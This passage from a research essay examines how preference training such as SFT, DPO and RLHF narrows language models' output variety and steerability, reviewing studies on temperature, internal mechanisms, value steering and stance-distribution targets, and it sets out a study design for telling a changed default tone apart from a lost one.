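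In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training by measuring the variety of poems at each stage of Tülu 3 70B's training, on a scale where the base model scored 45.4%. With one poem per request, variety was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% at both stages, about two-thirds of the base model's score. DPO roughly halved the variety that users would see by default, but had little effect on the variety that a different prompt could bring out.

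That doesn't mean the prompt recovers two thirds of the base model's original distribution. The model writes each poem in a list with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Asking for a list is also a request for variety in general, so five varied answers to the leaf blower question might still not include a blunt one.

### Does a higher temperature bring variety back?

If training had only sharpened the model's distribution, as typicality bias does in the formula, a higher temperature should roughly undo the sharpening. In the evidence so far, raising the temperature restores some variety but lowers quality.

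Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer questions from the World Values Survey as particular people from twelve countries, and divided the spread of the models' answers by that of the real ones. Two models that had been through DPO on survey answers scored 0.50 and 0.62 at temperature 0. At temperature 1 they scored 0.51 and 0.65. Always picking the top token was therefore not what hid the variety. But temperature 1 is just the model's own distribution, and Ziaei did not test anything higher, so the paper's claim that raising the temperature can't recover the spread goes too far. (In the Tülu 3 70B models, which had no survey training, SFT cut the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and DPO raised it slightly, to 0.64.)

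Raising the sampling temperature adds variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds that an OLMo model matches the entropy of its training text at a temperature of about 1.9. But the output at that temperature strayed further from the training text than real text did, and it scored as less natural under an independent model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model produced as much variety when thinking in several languages at temperature 1 as when thinking in English at temperature 2.

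A small calculation shows why heat is a blunt tool. Suppose a blunt opening has a probability of 0.01%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have a probability of one in a billion each, or 0.005% in total. Nearly everything else goes to one warm opening. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of each probability and rescales:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm opening | 99.985% | 38.6% |
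| Blunt opening | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Nonsense | 0.005% | 61% |

The blunt opening has become almost 40 times as likely, but most replies now start with nonsense.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in real models. They had a model continue its text from each of many possible next tokens, then used a judge model to decide which completions made sense. Far down the ranking, usable tokens were scattered among unusable ones. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to the unusable tokens, and a cut-off strict enough to exclude them also excluded many good alternatives. The problem appeared to some degree across 14 models, and it gets worse over a long response because the losses multiply from token to token. The researchers tested whether text made sense, not its tone, and they don't attribute the problem to preference training.

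Raising the temperature only in some places may be enough. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) show in *Control the Temperature* that a few positions in a maths solution cause most of the loss in accuracy. In one example, sampling "30" instead of "20" for the price of a pair of shoes made the final answer wrong. They trained a small classifier to recognise risky positions and always used the most likely token there, which gave a better balance of accuracy and variety at high temperatures. Their experiments covered only problems with checkable answers, so they did not test tone, where the obvious place to raise the temperature would be the first few words.

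### What preference training changes inside the network

An early study of the network's internals suggested that DPO leaves unwanted abilities in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. Each layer of such a network contains a block whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

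$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The vectors $v_i$ are part of the network's parameters, and the weights $m_i$, called activations, depend on the text so far. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors, when active, made insults and swearwords more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

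The toxic vectors had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after training. Their activations had fallen because small changes throughout the network steered its internal state away from the conditions that triggered them. Reactivating the vectors made the model toxic again. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO had bypassed the ability rather than removed it. The word rankings fit this conclusion. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model ranked a swearword first. After DPO, it ranked "work" first, but the swearword was still third.

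Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this account was incomplete. In four pre-DPO models, they set only the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO values, which produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's full effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these blocks. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

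The new study also found similarities of 0.99 between the vectors before and after training. I don't think that proves much about what a model can still do. Toxicity fell by half or more in all four models despite these tiny changes, and if they can suppress a behaviour, they might also damage an ability. The reactivation experiment is better evidence, but like Anand and colleagues' removal of an internal style direction, it requires access to the running network, which someone typing a prompt doesn't have.

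### When the request stops working

Some released models are worse than their base versions at adapting to what the prompt tells them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt contained a description and examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and the model had to predict the next answer. Accuracy was significantly lower after post-training in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, where the examples only show what the task is, accuracy was higher after post-training in 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 2.

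The drop was often small. Accuracy in predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Confidence changed more. For Gemma and Qwen, the average negative log-probability of the person's real answer more than doubled, so the post-trained models gave far too little probability to the answers they hadn't picked. These results don't isolate the effect of preference training. The loss also isn't inevitable, since base models that Sorensen and colleagues trained on a wide range of such prediction tasks mostly adapted as well as they had before that training.

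Dierking and colleagues ran the controlled version of this comparison. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite sides of one of six cultural values. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model towards each side of each value, which makes twelve runs per method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. At many points during training, they measured three things on questions left out of the training data:

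- **Default:** how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention either.
- **Steerability:** how often it follows an instruction to answer from a given side. A question counts only if the model follows the instructions for both sides.
- **Recognition:** how often it can identify which answer matches a description of one side. Again, it has to be right for both.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. "Recognition training" is a fix the researchers tried afterwards. A judge model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained side. In the last row, 7 is full agreement with the requested side.

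| | Before | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, multiple choice | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability, multiple choice | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition, multiple choice | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default, free text | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Steerability, free text | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After SFT, the model picked the trained side in multiple choice almost every time, even when the prompt told it to do the opposite. In free text, the loss came later and was much smaller. After 48 training steps, steerability in multiple choice had already dropped to 27%, while free-text answers arguing for the opposite side on request still scored 5.94. After 1,314 steps, the figures were 0.7% and 4.89. The model could therefore still, on average, argue somewhat for a view it almost never chose in multiple choice, which a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown.

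The DPO runs show that the default and steerability can come apart. GPT-4.1 mini's default had moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of $\beta$. Steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta = 2$ but fell below 25% at $\beta = 0.05$. (The paper uses the inverse of $\beta$, converted here.)

The RLHF results are less consistent. At $\beta = 0.2$ the default barely moved, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the model chose the trained side on 92% of questions. Steerability in multiple choice fell at every value of $\beta$, and faster at smaller values, which restrain the model less. In free text, a smaller $\beta$ didn't always mean less steerability. The score fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5, but it was lowest at $\beta = 0.1$, and the smallest $\beta$ had one of the higher scores.

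Some of that decline may be general damage to the model. The training computed the reward and the KL penalty over only the two answer options, so the penalty did not restrain the rest of the model's behaviour as it would in ordinary RLHF. By the end of the runs at $\beta = 0.1$, the two answer letters had only 13% of the next-token probability, compared with over 90% in the original model. The judge also rejected 31% of the free-text answers as malformed.

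### Inability or refusal?

The recognition test was meant to distinguish inability from refusal. A model that can identify the collectivist answer but doesn't give it when asked is refusing, while one that can't identify it is unable to comply. Steerability and recognition fell together during training, and most questions that failed on one measure also failed on the other. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

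I'm less sure that the test shows inability. A model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the recognition questions, because passing requires two correct answers, and a model that always picked the trained answer would pass none. The trained Llama passed 11%, which is worse than guessing. That looks more like a strong habit of choosing a certain answer in this format than a failure to remember what collectivism means. Its free-text answers still leaned towards the requested side, which also fits that reading.

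In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the SFT runs with 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the fall in steerability here. The original model was already poor at both tasks, so its scores had less room to fall.

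The repair worked in both experiments. The researchers took the Llama models after SFT and trained them only to match answers with descriptions, for both sides of a value. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. The gains carried over to work and family questions, which none of the training had covered. On the political questions, steerability rose to 66% and the default stayed at 90%.

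Such a quick recovery suggests that the models had kept most of what they needed. But recognition ended up higher than in the original model, so the extra training must also have taught something new. Some of the benefit may come from practice with the format, because the recognition prompts resemble the steering prompts. There was only one run per setting, and the repair had side effects. In one of the twelve runs, the default fell back to 35%. In another, only 21% of the free-text answers were usable.

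A user who asks for the collectivist answer and gets the individualist one can't retrain the model, so the loss matters to them even if more training could reverse it. A developer may be able to fix it easily, provided that someone tests for it.

It is unknown how often deployed models have this fault, and Dierking and colleagues say their set-up is not a model of deployed systems. Each copy in their experiment trained on about 220 to 250 questions about a single value, with the same side winning every time. Ordinary preference data mix many goals, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets take nearly the same stance. However, preferences can produce a one-sided default without being unanimous. When Dierking and colleagues flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the reward models still scored the majority side higher on nearly every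 question. At $\beta = 0.001$, the default favoured the trained side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, the figure was 70%.

### Setting the shares during training

Developers could also try to prevent a one-sided default in the first place. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can move a model's variety towards a target whether it starts out too low or too high. Dierking and colleagues build a target into the RLHF objective itself. The developer chooses a distribution $q$ that gives the share of replies each stance should have, and training adds a second penalty for straying from it:

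$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the model's actual distribution over stances and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each stance $s$ is a compromise between the target and the share it would have under ordinary RLHF:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

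The same mathematics applies to the earlier three-tone example, where ordinary RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ produced 99.99% warm replies and 7 blunt ones in 10 billion. Adding the new penalty, with a target of one third for each tone and $\lambda = 1$, would give 63.5% warm, 27.2% neutral and 9.3% blunt. Even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the blunt share would only fall to about 9%, because lowering $\beta$ weakens the old penalty but not the new one.

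The target controls only how often each stance appears. Replies that share a stance keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the 9% of replies that are blunt could still mostly use one stock phrasing.

The practical version, **stance-distribution matching**, needs a judge model to decide which prompts involve the value and to place each reply on a seven-point scale. It compares the target distribution with the pooled replies to all relevant prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so someone who asked the same question repeatedly would hear only one view.

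The researchers tried the method in two runs with an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target for a second value. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the second value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral. Many questions in the second run involved both values, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

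The same judge model supplied the training signal and the final ratings, so the improvement may be smaller when rated by a different judge. The runs also tested only the model's default behavior, so it is still unknown whether a model trained this way is any better at taking the opposite side on request.

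## How should a study separate a changed default from a lost option?

A study should compare checkpoints from just before and just after preference training and run three tests on each. The tests should measure which tone the model uses by default, whether it can write in the rarer tone on request, and whether it can recognise that tone in a finished text. The study has to control for prompt format, decoding, length and judging first, because differences in these can be mistaken for an effect of training in any test.

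### Prompt format

The chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, can narrow a model's output even when the weights stay the same. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five assistants the same tasks with their full template and as plain text. Plain text produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with plain text. The template also narrowed the stories of Tülu 3 8B SFT, which has had no preference training. A researcher who prompts a base model in plain text and an assistant through its template would wrongly attribute the template's effect to training.

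Dropping the template everywhere also makes assistants perform worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template, and the model solved 39% of school maths problems with the template but only 24% without it. Some of the extra variety seen without the template may come from this mismatch between training and prompt. They also trained a version without any markers and prompted it without them. On two of the three story tasks, its variety was closer to the templated model's than to the mismatched model's.

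A study can separate the effects of weights and format by varying one at a time. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) did this with eight pairs of base and post-trained models, using prompts that invite a model to talk about itself.

| | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers ("I'm just an AI") | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience ("I feel") | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

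In plain text, post-training nearly tripled claims of experience, and the template then almost eliminated them. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss the increase and suggest that post-training suppressed these claims. Maczan did not run the base models with a template, so it's unclear from the table whether the markers would have affected those models too.

Comparisons between SFT and preference training have a simpler remedy. Both checkpoints have learned the template, so both should use it. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) took useful precautions with models whose templates differed by size. It gave each trained model and its starting point the same template and checked the exact tokens of every prompt before testing.

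A base model may also continue a prompt instead of responding to it as a request. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) found that base models often treated a story prompt as a short text to complete. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) kept base models on task by giving them the first 20 tokens of a human story. The assistants' stories were less varied than the base models' even when both received this completion prompt, and using the chat template usually reduced the variety further.

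Supplying an opening is risky in a study of tone because the first few words can settle the tone. A neutral frame, such as a page of questions and answers, is safer but still suggests a register, so the study should give the base model several frames and report the results for each. Assistants may reply conversationally instead of completing the text they are given. When *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete a sentence, about a third of its replies were conversational, and the researchers had to write a stricter instruction.

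### Decoding, length and broken text

Different decoder settings can also create a false shift. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), an assistant sampled at a high temperature scored well on word variety because it wrote long, poor text. Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature added less variety with a template than without one, so the size of a format effect also depends on the temperature. The main comparison should use temperature 1 without a cut-off, to sample from the model's own distribution. A second run can use the settings that users get.

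Length matters because shorter texts score higher on most common measures of variety, as *Diverse, not Short* (2025) points out. The direction of a change can depend on whether a measure counts variety per token or per response. When Cheng and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B on stories, the per-token branching factor fell by 75%, from 8.7 to 2.2, but the total entropy per story rose by 29% because the post-trained model's stories were longer. Dividing by length doesn't fully remove its effect. On most tasks, the base models' longer responses were more predictable per token, and post-training weakened or reversed this relationship in 11 of 12 comparisons.

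Length can also distort tone labels. If each sentence has a 5% chance of sounding warm, a five-sentence reply has a 23% chance of containing a warm sentence, and a twenty-sentence reply has a 64% chance. The label should therefore describe the reply's main tone.

Asking for a fixed length won't make replies equally long. In *RECOM* (2026), five models were all told to stay under 50 words, and their average lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) cuts every text to the length of the shortest, but describes this as a crude control. In a study of tone, such cutting would also remove a warm closing line. The study can avoid this by comparing replies of similar length and reporting the lengths alongside the result.

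Broken text can make a base model look more varied than it usefully is. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences. The base version of Qwen3 14B averaged 9.3 groups per question and the post-trained version 3.6. Random text would score close to 10. The researchers looked at some of the base model's answers and found them meaningful, but the score doesn't measure whether answers make sense. They attribute the drop to "alignment", although the comparison covers all of post-training.

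A fixed rule can catch the worst cases of repetition. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, cut a text at the first phrase of at least ten characters that repeats five or more times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. Without templates, 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of outputs from Qwen models contained such repetition.

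A study should label unusable replies separately and report the share of blunt replies both among all replies and among usable ones. If 30% of a base model's replies are gibberish and 21% are blunt, then 30% of its usable replies are blunt. A trained model with no gibberish and 21% blunt replies would show no change as a share of all replies, but a fall of nine percentage points as a share of usable ones.

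### Judges with preferences of their own

Judge models often reward formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists or similar markup. Four strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The order of the answers made almost no difference.

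This bias can also affect a quality filter. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a judge rated a base model's answers 2.23 points below an assistant's. The paper treats this gap as an upper limit on the real difference, because the base model had no chat template and the judge may have marked its answers down for missing formatting.

Judges may favour their own answers too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separated this bias from real quality by comparing each judge's verdicts with the combined verdicts of three other models. Those three agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overstated its own win rate by 18.7 percentage points. The figure fell to 7.2 points after another model rewrote all the answers in one style.

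Such rewriting is useful for judging stance or quality, but it would erase the differences a study of tone is meant to measure. For tone, the judge should come from a different model family and answer a narrow question, such as "Is this reply blunt?", rather than choose the better reply. People should still check a sample of its labels from every checkpoint.

### The study, step by step

The study below asks whether preference training made bluntness rarer or removed it.

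1. **Choose the checkpoints.** Take the base model, the SFT model, the model after preference training and the finished model from one family, such as Tülu 3. The step from SFT to preference training is the one that answers the question. A family is unsuitable if its developer alternates between kinds of training, which Yang and colleagues describe as common.
2. **Write 200 questions** to which a blunt reply would be reasonable. Before drawing any samples, define "blunt" and set a threshold for practical loss, such as one reply in 1,000.
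3. **Measure the default.** Draw 20 replies to each question with no mention of tone.
4. **Measure the response to a request.** Draw another 20 with a short instruction such as "be blunt", and spread several wordings of it across the questions. Repeat the test with "be formal" as a control.
5. **Measure recognition.** Show the model a blunt and a warm reply with the same content and ask which is blunter. Ask which is warmer as well, and put the two replies in both orders. This gives four versions of each question, with five answers to each version.
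6. **Score rewrites.** If the weights are open, record the log-probabilities of blunt, warm and formal versions of the same answer, with and without the instruction.
7. **Label the replies.** Mix the replies from all checkpoints, hide their origin and have the judge label them.

The recognition test shows when a model is answering by a simple habit. A model that always picks the first reply, one that always picks the warm reply and one that guesses will all be right about half the time. But the model that always picks the first reply is right in only one of the two orders, and the model that always picks the warm reply is right only on questions about warmth.

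Each checkpoint produces 4,000 replies per condition. If the change in the blunt share varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the study can usually detect an average change of about 6 points. If none of the 4,000 replies in a condition is blunt, the average share over these questions is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. For a single question, the share could still be almost 14% even if none of 20 replies is blunt. The study can therefore establish practical loss on average, but not for any one question.

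The rewrites help explain why a request fails. The table shows invented values for the log-probability of a blunt rewrite minus that of a warm one.

| | Without the instruction | With "be blunt" | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −5 | +20 | 25 |
| After preference training | −33 | −8 | 25 |

The instruction to be blunt has exactly as much effect after training as before, but the default has moved too far for it to overcome. Even with the instruction, the warm wording is about 3,000 times as likely as the blunt one, so the model would seem to ignore the instruction if we looked only at samples. A stronger prompt might still produce the blunt wording. If the effect had dropped to 2, the model would have become less responsive to the instruction itself.

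### What each result supports

If the model's default has changed and it doesn't reply bluntly when asked, it is worth testing it again after a short round of retraining on blunt replies, or on recognising them.

| Result after preference training | What it supports | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The default falls, but requests succeed | Training changed the default and left the option available | The model may have kept only a narrow, stock version of bluntness |
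| The default and requests fall, but recognition holds | The model can identify the tone, but a refusal or a strong habit stops it from writing that way | Recognising a tone may be easier than writing in it, or the requests may be too weak |
| All three fall | Practical loss, possibly including loss of the ability | Training may have damaged instruction-following in general |
| All three fall, but brief retraining restores them | Training suppressed the tone and left much of the ability in place | Retraining may have taught the tone again |

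If the trained model still gives blunt replies whenever users ask for them, the researcher can compare how varied those replies are before and after training. If they now all open with the same phrase, users have still lost part of the option.

The control request helps interpret the second and third results. If "be formal" fails as often as "be blunt", the problem isn't specific to bluntness. If only "be blunt" fails, the next step is to try longer prompts with examples, though success with those is weaker evidence.

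For retraining, a suitable control is an invented style that the model has never used, taught with the same number of examples. If bluntness returns after ten updates and the invented style takes 500, the model had probably kept much of what it needed to be blunt. But the speed of recovery can also depend on other factors. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that later training can reverse earlier alignment, and that the reversal is stronger when the model's distribution is narrower. A model with a very one-sided default might recover bluntness quickly for that reason alone.

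Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, recovered variety by restoring selected layers of a post-trained model to their base-model values. This helps locate the layers where the narrowing happens, but it can't show that the trained weights still contained the missing variety, because the restored layers may have reintroduced it.

### Testing for pure reweighting

If training only changed how often the model uses each tone, the mix of blunt replies to each question should stay the same. A researcher can check this by labelling the blunt replies for a second feature, such as whether they mention rakes, and comparing how common it is for each question before and after training.

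A study has to make the comparison question by question. Suppose that 60% of the blunt replies about leaf blowers mention rakes and none of those about loud parties do. With 100 blunt replies to each question before training, 30% of all blunt replies mention rakes. If training leaves 40 blunt replies about leaf blowers and 10 about parties, that overall share rises to 48%, even though the share for each question hasn't changed.

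Twenty replies per question are too few for this test. If the blunt share falls from 30% to 3%, they will include about six blunt replies before training and usually none or one after it. Drawing 1,000 replies to each of 20 of the questions would be better, because it would give about 6,000 blunt replies before training and 600 after it. If a third of the blunt replies to every question mentioned rakes before training, about 200 of the 600 should mention them under pure reweighting, give or take 24.

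With open weights, the researcher can instead take blunt replies from the earlier model and check whether replies to the same question have equal log-probability ratios, $\Delta$. But unequal ratios, like changed proportions, may mean only that the reward also favors some blunt replies over others. Judges may well prefer a blunt reply that gives a reason to one that doesn't, and a small $\beta$ turns even a modest preference into a large difference in $\Delta$.

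If the reward model is available, the researcher can score the same replies with it and plot the differences in $\Delta$ against the differences in reward. Under the formula for the best RLHF model, the points should fall on a line with slope $1/\beta$. If they do, training still only reweighted the replies, using a more detailed reward. If they are scattered widely, training may have stopped short of the optimum, or updates on other prompts may have affected these replies.

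This second check doesn't work with the reward implied by DPO. DPO defines that reward as $\beta\Delta$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the points would always fall on the line. More generally, any trained model with the same support as its reference model is a reweighting of it under some reward. The check is informative only if the reward comes from elsewhere, such as from people who rate the blunt replies separately.

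### Closed models

Outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's tone comes from preference training if there is no public base version to compare it with. They can still test which tone the model uses by default, whether it produces another tone when asked, and whether it recognizes that tone. But if every request fails, they can't tell whether the model lost the ability to produce the requested tone or never had it.

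The results also describe the whole service, not just the model. Kwon and Zou studied only open models because a company may add hidden instructions or edit the output. An outsider usually can't remove the chat template either.

Rewording the prompt shows how much a narrow default depends on the request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), all five alternative phrasings produced more variety than the original prompt. Asking the model to answer as a poet increased variety most, by 30% across the pooled models. The researchers rule out length as the cause because phrasings with shorter replies tended to gain more. That argument is weak if the measure favours short texts. Better evidence is that one phrasing tripled the length of the replies and still increased variety.

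A study can also compare the model's replies with human replies to the same prompts, but the gap between them doesn't show what training changed, and its size depends on which people wrote the replies. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the finished model's combined share of surprise, curiosity and conflict was about 21 percentage points below that of *New Yorker* authors, but only about 6 points below that of writers on a public website.

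Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, so researchers can run controlled comparisons, as Dierking and colleagues did with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. Researchers could use the same service for the retraining test. Such experiments show how the current model responds to further preference training, but not what the developer's original training did to it.
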